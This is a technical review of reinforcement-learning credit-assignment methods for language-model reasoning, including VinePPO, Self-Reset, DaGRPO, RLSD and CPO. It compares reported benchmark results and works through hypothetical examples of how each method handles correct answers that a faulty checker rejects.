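VinePPO, introduced in 2024, is the starting point for this family of methods. It modifies Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) by replacing the value network, a second model that predicts rewards, with the average reward of nine continuations sampled from each step boundary. Every token in a step gets the step's credit as its advantage.

The rest of the training procedure is the same as PPO's, including settings that the researchers had tuned for PPO, so any difference in results comes from the value estimates. They trained two models, RhoMath with 1.1 billion parameters and DeepSeekMath with 7 billion, on GSM8K and on MATH. Each method got 64 responses per question over the whole run, not counting VinePPO's extra continuations. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved:

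| Model and benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | PPO | VinePPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RhoMath 1.1B, GSM8K | 40.3 | 44.6 | 50.1 | 53.4 |
| RhoMath 1.1B, MATH | 15.5 | 17.8 | 18.1 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | 69.6 | 74.8 | 78.9 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH | 32.8 | 36.4 | 42.8 | 46.0 |

VinePPO scored 5 to 10 points higher than GRPO, but PPO also beat GRPO in every comparison. VinePPO's gain over PPO, 1.2 to 4.9 points, is therefore the better measure of what resampling adds.

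VinePPO did better with more continuations per point. With RhoMath on MATH, it scored 19.9 with one, 21.2 with three and 23.0 with nine. Even a single continuation, which can only produce an estimate of 0 or 1, did better than PPO's trained network.

To find out why, the researchers estimated the true values with 256 continuations per point. PPO's value network started with low accuracy and eventually came within 0.05 of the true value about 65% of the time, while VinePPO did so 70% to 90% of the time. For most of training, PPO's network was also close to chance at picking the best of five possible next steps.

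VinePPO's value estimates are surprisingly accurate for nine samples. An average of nine right-or-wrong scores is always a multiple of one ninth, so it can't come within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5, and it seldom comes that close to other middling values. Most points must therefore have had true values near 0 or 1, so the outcome was practically settled by then. If so, most of the credit belongs to a few steps.

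Each VinePPO training step took up to five times as long as a PPO step with the smaller model, RhoMath, and up to twice as long with the larger one, DeepSeekMath. But VinePPO needed far fewer steps, so on MATH it reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with RhoMath and two thirds with DeepSeekMath.

Li and colleagues report a much larger overhead, orders of magnitude more inference. The two accounts are compatible because one measures overhead in hours and the other in generated text. Suppose a response has ten equal steps and each continuation is as long as the text it replaces. Nine continuations from the start and nine from each of the nine step boundaries then add up to about 50 times the length of the response. Modern hardware generates many continuations in parallel, so the hours grow much more slowly. But for a response with a hundred steps, the continuations add up to about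 450 times its length, and today's reasoning models write far longer responses than the models in these experiments did.

Later methods restart from fewer places or make more use of the continuations. *TreeRPO* (2025) samples a tree of solutions and compares the branches at each step, as GRPO compares whole responses. It reports a gain of 2.9 points over GRPO. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assigns credit to segments longer than a token and shorter than a response.

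### One misread answer, step by step

The following hypothetical calculation doesn't come from any of these papers. Suppose the policy's chance of reaching a correct answer is 0.3 at one point in a response, 0.6 one step later and 0.9 two steps later. The checker rejects a quarter of correct answers at random and accepts no wrong ones, so the measured values are 0.225, 0.45 and 0.675. The policy then writes the correct answer, and the checker happens to reject it.

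| Part of the response | Credit with a perfect checker | Credit with the faulty checker, answer accepted | Credit with the faulty checker, answer rejected | GRPO without the standard deviation, answer rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First sound step | +0.3 | +0.225 | +0.225 | −0.225 |
| Second sound step | +0.3 | +0.225 | +0.225 | −0.225 |
| Writing the answer | +0.1 | +0.325 | −0.675 | −0.225 |
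| Sum of credits | +0.7 | +0.775 | −0.225 | – |

For simplicity, the last column uses 0.225 as the acceptance rate for the whole question. Standard GRPO would divide by the standard deviation and give every token an advantage of −0.54.

The two sound steps get the same credit whether or not the checker misreads this response, because their values come from other continuations. The verdict on this response affects only the last credit. NTHR couldn't do this for an unusual solution, and BCPG-NSA, whose step labels don't depend on the checker, could do it only with a negative β.

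The entire penalty for a misreading falls on the written answer, and even there the errors average out. The checker accepts the answer three times out of four, so writing it earns 0.75 × 0.325 − 0.25 × 0.675 = +0.075 on average. This is three quarters of the credit it would earn under a perfect checker, the same reduction as for the two steps. Under GRPO, random errors average out only across other responses, which works poorly if few of them contain the same steps.

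If the policy finishes its reasoning and writes the answer in the same step, the −0.675 credit applies to both the reasoning and the answer. The estimates are also noisy. With nine continuations per point, the first sound step would get negative credit about 10% of the time, compared with about 6% under a perfect checker.

### When the misreading follows a pattern

If the checker rejects every correct answer to a question, for instance because it can't parse sets, no continuation from any point succeeds. All values and credits are then 0, so resampling provides no training signal. GRPO provides none for such a question either, but resampling generates 50 times as much text.

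A misreading that affects only one approach has a worse effect. In the triangle question, suppose the usual method leads to 15/2, which the checker accepts, and the measured starting value is 0.6. One response begins by placing the triangle on a coordinate grid. If the policy always writes 7.5 when it uses the grid, and the checker always rejects 7.5, the value drops to 0 after this first step. The first step therefore gets −0.6, and the remaining steps, including the misread answer, get 0.

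Choosing the grid caused the rejection, so the method has assigned the credit correctly by its own definition. But the grid was a sound choice, and it gets the same penalty as under GRPO without division by the standard deviation; only the later steps avoid the penalty.

The result is much better if the policy sometimes writes the fraction. If it always solves the problem after choosing the grid, and writes 15/2 half of the time, the value after the first step is 0.5. Choosing the grid then gets only −0.1, and writing 7.5 gets −0.5. Resampling can distinguish the effect of the method from the effect of the notation only if the policy varies the notation.

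### Self-Reset: restarting where the policy sees an error

VinePPO restarts from every step. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-Reset Policy Optimization, which restarts from only one point per question. The policy writes each response in up to 20 steps, each with an end marker. The program samples responses to a question until the checker rejects one, then prompts the policy to identify the first faulty step in it. The program keeps the steps before that one and samples four continuations. A simpler version, Random-Reset, picks the step at random.

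The program compares the four continuations, as in GRPO, and trains the policy only on the new text, so the steps it kept get neither a reward nor a penalty. The group's mean reward, which GRPO subtracts from each reward, estimates the value at the restart point. The policy also trains on four ordinary responses to the same question. This even split of eight responses did better on most benchmarks than using all eight for continuations.

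The program discards the rejected response. Samanta and colleagues say this keeps the ordinary responses independent samples. But always removing the first failure raises the group's average success rate above the policy's. For a policy that succeeds half of the time, about 62% of the remaining responses would be successes on average.

The paper also gives a theoretical reason to choose the restart point carefully. Let p be the share of points at which some next step would raise the expected reward by at least a fixed amount. A perfect test for such points reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of 1/p². It also raises the guaranteed improvement per update by a factor of 1/p according to the paper, or 1/(2p) with the theorem's constants included. If one point in ten qualifies, the test reduces the samples needed by a factor of 100 and, with the constants included, makes the guarantee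 five times as large. The theorem covers only a single update and assumes a perfect test, but the policy's own judgement is imperfect.

### Gains outside the training problems

Samanta and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3-7B on 400 olympiad problems, going through them twice in batches of 32, which makes about 25 batches. Besides GRPO, the baselines were two methods that have the model revise its own attempts and a version of Guo's method that samples a tree of continuations. Self-Reset had the best score on seven of ten benchmarks with Qwen and on six with OLMo. This table shows some of the Qwen results, with the standard deviation over three runs:

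| Benchmark | Untrained | GRPO | Random-Reset | Self-Reset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olympiad problems | 26.0 | 25.0 ± 1.5 | 25.7 ± 0.9 | 25.5 ± 1.2 |
| StrategyQA | 71.4 | 69.5 ± 2.8 | 69.6 ± 3.9 | 74.9 ± 0.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 65.8 | 66.1 ± 16.7 | 77.7 ± 2.3 | 80.6 ± 0.9 |
| Materials science | 30.0 | 29.4 ± 5.7 | 37.5 ± 2.9 | 39.3 ± 2.6 |
| Physics | 26.6 | 26.9 ± 6.8 | 39.8 ± 13.0 | 45.5 ± 11.8 |

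None of these methods improved Qwen on olympiad problems, the only kind it trained on. The large gains are on commonsense and science questions. Samanta and colleagues take these gains as a sign that the training generalises, but it is odd that a better way of assigning credit for olympiad mathematics should help with other subjects and not with olympiad problems.

The variation between runs suggests that some of the differences may instead come from how often the evaluation program could read the answers. Random-Reset with OLMo averaged 56.9 on CommonsenseQA, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. After 25 batches, the random seed is unlikely to affect a model's common sense that much, but it might affect how the model presents its answers. Counting the responses without a readable answer would test this.

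It is also unclear how much the policy's choice of restart point adds. Samanta and colleagues describe Random-Reset as comparable to GRPO, but on the last three benchmarks in the table it achieved 69% to 82% of Self-Reset's gain over GRPO. With OLMo, Random-Reset did worse than GRPO on the same three benchmarks, while Self-Reset did better than GRPO.

The programming results are more consistent. On 383 LiveCodeBench problems, OLMo reached the same pass rates two to three times faster with Self-Reset than with GRPO or Random-Reset. The evaluation reused the training problems but with different unit tests.

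Self-Reset processed only 8% more tokens than GRPO in this experiment, because the continuations reuse the reasoning steps that the program kept. Training still took 51% longer, because the continuations can't start until the policy has identified a step. If the reported speed-up refers to training steps, the speed-up in hours is a factor of about 1.3 to 2.

### How well the policy finds its own errors

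To check the restart points in the programming runs, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 mark the step at which each failed solution went wrong. The policy restarted at or before that step about half the time, so the text it kept did not contain the error. At least one of four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of these cases, compared with 16.3% when the policy restarted after the marked step.

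Samanta and colleagues conclude that locating the error accurately makes a restart productive. That is plausible, but restarting earlier also leaves more of the solution to rewrite. A restart at the first step always counts as free of errors, even though it is just a fresh attempt. The policy tended to choose steps in the early middle of the solution, while Random-Reset chose evenly across the whole solution. Comparing the policy with random restarts that favour early steps to the same degree would show how much the policy's ability to locate errors contributes.

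The policy seems to put little work into that judgement. In 98% of cases, OLMo's reply was only the step number, with no analysis.

Many restarts also gave the policy no learning signal because all four continuations got the same result. This happened in 65% to 88% of groups, depending on the stage of training, usually because all four failed. The success rate of individual continuations rose from 3.9% to 12.5% over the 11 training steps, so the share of useful restarts grew.

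### Looking for an error in a correct response

Self-Reset cannot detect when the checker has misread a response. Its instructions state that the final answer is incorrect and "therefore at least one step contains an error". The policy must reply with exactly one step number and cannot answer that every step is sound. If the checker has misread a correct answer, the policy therefore has to label a correct step as wrong. The theory also assumes that a solution without an error always earns the reward.

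What happens next depends on which step the policy names. If it names the last step of the coordinate-grid solution that ends in 7.5, the program keeps the reasoning and samples four new endings. If one of them gives 15/2 and three give 7.5, the first gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. The policy therefore learns to write the fraction, and the update doesn't change the grid method. This is about the best outcome possible without correcting the verdict.

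If the policy names the first step instead, the program deletes the grid. Suppose three of the new solutions use the ordinary method and end in 15/2, while one returns to the grid and ends in 7.5. That one gets −1.73, the largest penalty possible in a group of four, so the policy is penalized a second time for the same sound idea.

Nobody has measured which outcome is more common. The audit of restart points covered only programming, where unit tests determine the reward and no answer has to be extracted from text. The preference for early steps is worrying, but it was found in solutions that mostly contained real errors.

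In both cases, the original misread response isn't penalized because the program discards it. This protects only one response per question, so if the checker also misreads one of the four ordinary responses, that response gets GRPO's usual penalty. Self-Reset also never rewards the steps it keeps, whereas the sound steps in the earlier calculation gained +0.225 each. If all four continuations end in a form the checker can't read, the restart has no effect.

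Showing the policy the reference answer would help, since it could then notice that 7.5 equals 15/2. InT, the method by Yang and colleagues, goes further and gives the model a full human solution when it looks for the error. A smaller change would be to let the policy say when it finds no faulty step in a response, and to send those responses to a second checker such as TinyV. Self-Reset already asks the policy about a rejected response to nearly every question, so this would add only the second check.

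## Choosing which tokens to penalise from the model's own probabilities

Restarting a response from several points gives detailed credit, but the policy has to generate a lot of extra text. Using the probability that the policy gave each token when generating it takes less computation, because training computes these probabilities anyway. Most methods that use them need no step labels or extra responses, and at most a second pass over existing text.

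### How a group offsets false penalties

Suppose the checker accepts four of eight responses, and all eight begin with the same sentence. The accepted responses push that sentence up with an advantage of +1 each, the rejected ones push it down with −1 each, and the pushes cancel. If only two of the rejected responses contain the sentence, the net push is +2. So although GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage, a step loses probability overall only if it appears in a larger share of the rejected responses than of the accepted ones. (This ignores differences in length.)

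Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Groups in Critic-Free RLVR* that sampling a group of responses to each question is more important for preventing "false penalties on negative samples" than for showing how hard the question is, which is the usual explanation. Training on one response per question removes this protection, and the training program then has to compare each reward with the average over other questions. If half the batch succeeds, a failed response gets −0.5 on every token, and there is no accepted response to the same question to raise the probability of its sound steps again.

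*The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) gives evidence that the effect is large in practice. During GRPO training, the proportion of tokens whose probability rose was very similar in accepted and rejected responses, so a response's advantage poorly predicted how its tokens' probabilities would change. This pattern largely disappeared when training left out the rejected responses. GRPO also changed template and formatting tokens much less than training on accepted responses alone, and put more of the update on reasoning.

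Like NTHR, cancellation does nothing for an unusual method in a misread response.

### Shielding high-probability tokens

Wu and colleagues replace the missing protection with a filter that removes the penalty from high-probability tokens in failed responses and leaves successful responses unchanged. This makes sense if we treat probability as a substitute for the rest of the group, because a token that the policy writes almost every time would also appear in most successful responses to the question, if there were any.

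*FlashREINFORCE*, from NVIDIA, reprints the main scores. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 35.3 on five maths benchmarks when trained with the filter and one response per question. It averaged 36.3 when trained using GRPO with 16 responses per question and the same total number of responses. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, Qwen2.5-7B completed 90.5% of tasks in familiar settings and 86.3% in new ones, compared with 78.6% and 76.8% when trained with GRPO. Wu and colleagues fairly describe these results as comparable on reasoning and better on agent tasks.

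It is less clear that the filter is responsible. *FlashREINFORCE* also uses one response per question, and its main runs have no token filter, yet it completed 98.3% and 96.5% of the same ALFWorld tasks. It also compared two ways of dividing 128 responses per update: one response to each of 128 questions, or four responses to each of 32. Average accuracy on two years of AIME, over 30 evaluations, differed by less than half a point between the two. If cancellation within groups mattered a lot, the second arrangement should have done better.

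One possible explanation is that responses to the same question offset one another across updates instead of within them. The training set had only 1,460 questions, so the single-response run trained on each one about 350 times in 4,000 updates.

The other explanation is that failed responses tend to be longer, so they dominate the update if every token in the batch counts equally. For example, a successful response of 1,000 tokens at +0.5 has a total upward weight of 500, while a failed response of 3,000 tokens at −0.5 has a downward weight of 1,500. *FlashREINFORCE* averages within each response first, which gives the two equal weight. When the researchers switched this off in a tool-use run, the share of responses cut off at the length limit rose from 18.8% to 45.3% within about 150 updates. Some of the damage attributed to false penalties in single-response training may therefore come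 from long failures outweighing short successes, which is a simpler problem to fix.

### DaGRPO: cancellation as a lost signal

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DaGRPO*, see the same cancellation as a defect. If a token appears in the same context in an accepted response j and a rejected response k, its combined weight is proportional to

A_j / length_j + A_k / length_k

where A_j is positive and A_k is negative. When the two terms are about equal, the policy learns nothing from the shared token, even if it is a valid step. Xie and colleagues argue that this discards useful structure and makes training unstable.

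The two views can be reconciled. Cancellation keeps GRPO from either penalising or reinforcing a shared step. The lack of reinforcement is a loss only if the policy would benefit from taking that step more often, and there is probably little to gain if every response to a question already contains it.

DaGRPO filters whole responses rather than tokens, and unlike the other methods here it needs a judge. OpenAI's GPT-4o scores every response from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a solution from DeepSeek-R1. An accepted response stays in the update only if it scores at least 3 points more than the best rejected response. A rejected response stays only if it scores at least 3 points less than the worst accepted one. DaGRPO also adds DeepSeek-R1's solutions to the groups so that the model has something to learn from on hard questions.

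With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the full method averaged 48.8 on six maths benchmarks, compared with 44.1 for GRPO. Most of that gain comes from the added solutions, since DaGRPO scored 45.9 without them. LUFFY, an earlier method that also adds outside solutions, scored 47.1. The masking therefore seems to add about 1.8 points over GRPO and 1.7 over LUFFY. The GRPO run was unusually unstable, with gradient norms as high as 10¹⁰, so a better-tuned baseline might have narrowed the gap.

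A single misread response can remove every accepted response from the update. Suppose GPT-4o recognises that a rejected response is correct and gives it a 9. That response then leaves the update and rightly avoids the penalty. But all the accepted responses leave too, because none can score 3 points more than 9 on a scale that ends at 10. Only the penalties on clearly wrong responses remain. The training program would lose less if it used GPT-4o's score to correct the reward, since the score already takes the final answer into account.

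### Filtering by uncertainty

An appendix to *FlashREINFORCE* tests a different token filter, which applies the penalty only to a fixed share of the tokens in each failed response, those with the highest entropy. Entropy is high when the policy spreads probability across many possible next tokens and close to zero when it gives nearly all the probability to one. As a check, the researchers marked the places where failed attempts at computer-terminal tasks went wrong. Of these, 72% were in the top fifth of their response by entropy, compared with 20% of random spans of the same length.

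These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (average of five maths benchmarks) and for Qwen2.5-7B solving maths problems with a Python tool (best average of three benchmarks):

| Tokens penalised in failed responses | Maths, 2,000 updates | Maths, 4,000 updates | Tool use, best score | Tool calls per response, updates 601–700 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 36.89 | 37.09 | 37.0 | 3.30 |
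| Most uncertain 90% | 37.91 | 37.01 | 39.4 | 3.72 |
| Most uncertain 20% | 36.80 | – | 32.2 | 0.03 |
| None | – | – | 13.1 | 0.00 |

The light filter's advantage in maths was gone by 4,000 updates. It is surprising that the filter made any difference, because the most predictable tenth of tokens mostly have probabilities very close to 1 and gradients close to zero, so removing their penalties should change little. The exceptions are tokens where the policy was nearly certain of one continuation but sampled another. These produce large gradients, and the filter removes their penalties too. That could explain the gain of 2.4 points in tool use, but so could ordinary variation between runs.

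Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TTPO*, do the opposite with exactly these tokens. Their method scores each token in a failed response by

−ln(probability) × (1 − normalised entropy)

and penalises only the half with the higher scores. An improbable token in a place where the policy was otherwise sure of itself ranks highest. With Qwen3-1.7B, removing this mask lowered the average on three competition benchmarks from 44.3 to 41.6. More than half of the difference came from one of the three.

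TTPO is also a useful test of wrong penalties, because it has no reference answers and treats the most common answer among 64 responses as correct. On the 2026 AIME, that answer was wrong for about 85% of questions. TTPO penalises responses that disagree with it, but about a fifth of those responses to these questions were correct. Training on the test questions themselves still raised the model's average from 38.0 to 45.2. Much of this gain may come from the other half of TTPO, which trains the policy on the responses that agree with the most common answer.

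### Training on successes alone

Dropping all penalties would also spare misread responses, but it led to a much lower score in the main ablation of *FlashREINFORCE*. After 700 updates, the tool-using policy scored 9.8 when it learned from successes alone and 36.2 when it also learned from failures. The policy trained only on successes had stopped calling the tool, but that can't fully explain its low score, because a GRPO run on the same task also stopped calling the tool within about 200 updates and still scored 30.3 after 600.

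The loss was much smaller in the maths training by Deng and colleagues. The two experiments differ in the model, the task and the number of responses per question, so it is hard to say which of these makes penalties essential. Xu and Fang (2026) argue for learning from successes alone. They reason that penalising a few sampled failures is unlikely to cover a meaningful part of the many ways to be wrong. Their method, POPO, limits how strongly each accepted response can influence the update.

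A developer who wants to train a model only on accepted responses should check that training stays stable over hundreds of updates, because a short run might not reveal instability.

### Comparing probabilities with and without the answer

The filters so far use only the probabilities the policy computed while generating the response. Other methods also run the finished response through the model a second time, with the reference answer or a full solution in the prompt, and compare each token's probability in the two passes. A lower probability in the second pass suggests that the token leads away from the answer.

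The most direct use of this comparison is on-policy self-distillation, which trains the policy to match the better-informed probabilities. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Distilled RLVR* that accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps of this training and then fell. The trained model also began to refer to a "reference solution" that wasn't in its prompt, because it had learned to imitate a model with information it didn't have.

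Their own method, RLSD, lets the checker decide whether a response's tokens go up or down and uses the comparison only to adjust by how much. For a rejected response, the new advantage of a token is

A × [(1 − λ) + λ × clip(P / P_ref, 0.8, 1.2)]

Here A is GRPO's advantage, P is the token's original probability and P_ref is its probability when the prompt includes the reference answer. For rejected responses, the ratio is P/P_ref, so the penalty shrinks if the reference answer makes a token more likely. For accepted responses, the ratio is P_ref/P. The clip keeps the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. Because the multiplier is always positive, it never changes the direction of a token's update.

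The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that also reads images, for 200 steps. It averaged 56.18 on five benchmarks, compared with 53.86 for GRPO and 51.49 before training. GRPO was still behind after 400 steps.

This is a large gain for such a small intervention. The coefficient λ starts at 0.5 and falls to 0 over the first 50 steps. Even at the start, the multiplier can't go below 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, so a token's penalty is reduced by at most 10%, and after step 50 it isn't reduced at all. Only about 3% to 6% of tokens reached the limits of the clip. Either the first few steps have a disproportionately large effect on the rest of training, or something other than credit assignment explains part of the difference. Several runs with different seeds would help to tell which.

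The researchers also kept only questions that a smaller model had failed in all four attempts. This may have raised the share of false negatives, as choosing hard questions probably did in the TinyV experiments.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entropy*, add the comparison to the advantage instead of multiplying by it. Their method, Contrastive Policy Optimization (CPO), computes

δ = ln(P_ref / P)

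and gives a token in a rejected response the advantage

A + min(0.025 × δ, |A| / 2)

The second term can cancel at most half of the penalty, but no such limit applies to how much it can add. If the whole group has the same reward, A is 0 and the token gets 0.025 × δ.

To test whether δ reflects correctness, the researchers sampled 16 continuations from the first token in each response whose δ crossed a threshold. Accuracy was about 57% at the boundary where δ is 0 and about 48% after tokens that the reference had made ten times less likely. But continuations after tokens with a positive δ were no more accurate than those at the boundary. So δ can be used to find some bad tokens, but in this test it didn't identify the good ones, which matter for reducing a wrong penalty. The drop after bad tokens may partly reflect harder questions, which probably produce more of them.

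Xu and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with CPO solved an average of 70.2% of problems at least once in 16 attempts across seven benchmarks, compared with 62.5% for GRPO and 62.3% before training. Over three runs, the averages were 69.4 ± 0.8 for CPO and 62.4 ± 0.7 for GRPO, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But they call the difference modest when the model gives only one answer per problem, so CPO seems mainly to preserve variety that GRPO loses. The second pass adds about 20% to the training time.

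CPO probably does this without sparing many tokens in rejected responses. A probability can't exceed 1, so a token that the policy gave a probability of 0.5 has a δ of at most 0.69, which reduces its penalty by at most 0.017. To halve a penalty of 1, the reference would have to give the token almost 500 million times the probability that the policy gave it. But δ has no lower bound, and its average over everything the policy might write at a given point is minus the KL divergence between the two distributions, which is never positive. The extra term therefore adds more to penalties than it takes away.

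### One correct response, five methods

In the earlier triangle question, the checker accepts four of eight responses. One of the four rejected responses places the triangle on a coordinate grid. Its reasoning is correct, but it gives the answer as 7.5, while the reference answer is 15/2. Under GRPO, every token in this response has an advantage of −1.

The table follows four of its tokens. Their probabilities are invented:

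| Token | Original probability | Probability given the reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A routine word | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The word that introduces the grid | 0.10 | 0.10 with the answer only, 0.02 with a full solution |
| A number in a sound calculation | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| The "7" in 7.5 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

The "7" becomes unlikely because a model that has seen 15/2 gives more probability to writing a fraction. The two values for the grid differ because RLSD and CPO show the model different things. RLSD shows it only the final answer, which is compatible with any valid solution. Judging by an example in the paper, CPO shows it a full worked solution, and a model that has just read the usual solution is less likely to start with a grid.

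The next table shows how much of GRPO's penalty remains if Wu's filter shields tokens with a probability above 0.8, the routine word is among the most predictable tenth of tokens, and GPT-4o gives the response a 9.

| Token | Wu's filter | *FlashREINFORCE*, light filter | DaGRPO | RLSD, first step | CPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine word | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Introducing the grid | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 104% |
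| Sound calculation | 0% | 100% | 0% | 97% | 100% |
| "7" | 100% | 100% | 0% | 110% | 107% |

Only DaGRPO removes the whole penalty, and it has an outside judge. It also discards the four accepted responses.

Among the methods that use the policy's own probabilities, Wu's filter does best. Choosing the grid was unusual, so that choice keeps its penalty. Most of the steps that follow are predictable once the policy is working on a grid, so the filter shields them. Resampling from intermediate steps gives a similar result if the policy always writes 7.5 after choosing the grid. The filter needs no extra text, but it would also shield wrong steps if the policy was confident about them.

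The two comparisons with the reference hardly help, and both increase the penalty on the answer. The increase has some benefit, because it pushes the policy towards writing the fraction. In RLSD, the increase could be much larger than the table shows. The algorithm in the paper clips the ratio on both sides, but the final formula takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped products, which removes the upper limit when the advantage is negative. The "7" has a ratio of 0.60/0.03, so its penalty would be 20 times GRPO's.

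*RLCSD* (2026) could spread the checker's error to other responses. It compares a token's probability given a correct solution with its probability given incorrect ones, which it takes from the rejected responses. If the grid solution is among them, the method uses it as an example of an incorrect solution, and other responses that use a grid may lose credit. Averaging over several incorrect solutions reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

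None of the methods in the table turns the mistaken penalty into a reward. The filters and DaGRPO multiply it by 0 or 1, RLSD multiplies it by a positive number, and CPO keeps at least half of it. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026), which trains on one response per question, also uses weights that can't be negative. A 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained this way did slightly better than GRPO in maths but completed 32.1% of familiar ALFWorld games, compared with 40.0% for GRPO. Pure self-distillation could reward the sound steps because it ignores the verdict, but it has the problems that led Yang and colleagues to bring the verdict back.

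### When the checker rejects the whole group

When all eight responses get the same reward, every advantage in CPO is 0. Each token then gets 0.025 × δ, whether the checker accepted all eight responses or rejected them all.

Suppose the answer is a set, the checker can't parse sets, and all eight responses are correct. GRPO learns nothing from them, and neither do the filters or RLSD, which only rescale GRPO's advantage. Under CPO, a sound step whose probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9 when the model sees the reference gets an advantage of +0.015. This is tiny compared with GRPO's usual advantages, but it has the right sign. The answer also gets a positive advantage if the responses write the set as the reference does. VeriGate can also learn from such groups, but it needs a process reward model.

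Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on groups with equal rewards, and its average rose from 62.3 to 64.5. The result combines groups that the checker rejected with groups it accepted, so it isn't direct evidence about misread answers.

If the reference answer is wrong, the checker rejects every correct response, and CPO penalises the tokens that lead away from the wrong answer. GRPO would not update the model on a group whose responses were all rejected.

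LENS, the method in *Don't Waste Mistakes* (Feng, Jain and colleagues, 2025), also trains on fully rejected groups, but it would do harm here. It penalises a rejected response more heavily the more confident the policy was in it. This is reasonable if the checker is right, since a confident mistake needs more correction than a guess. But if the checker can't read the answer, the most confident response is quite likely to be correct, and LENS penalises it most.
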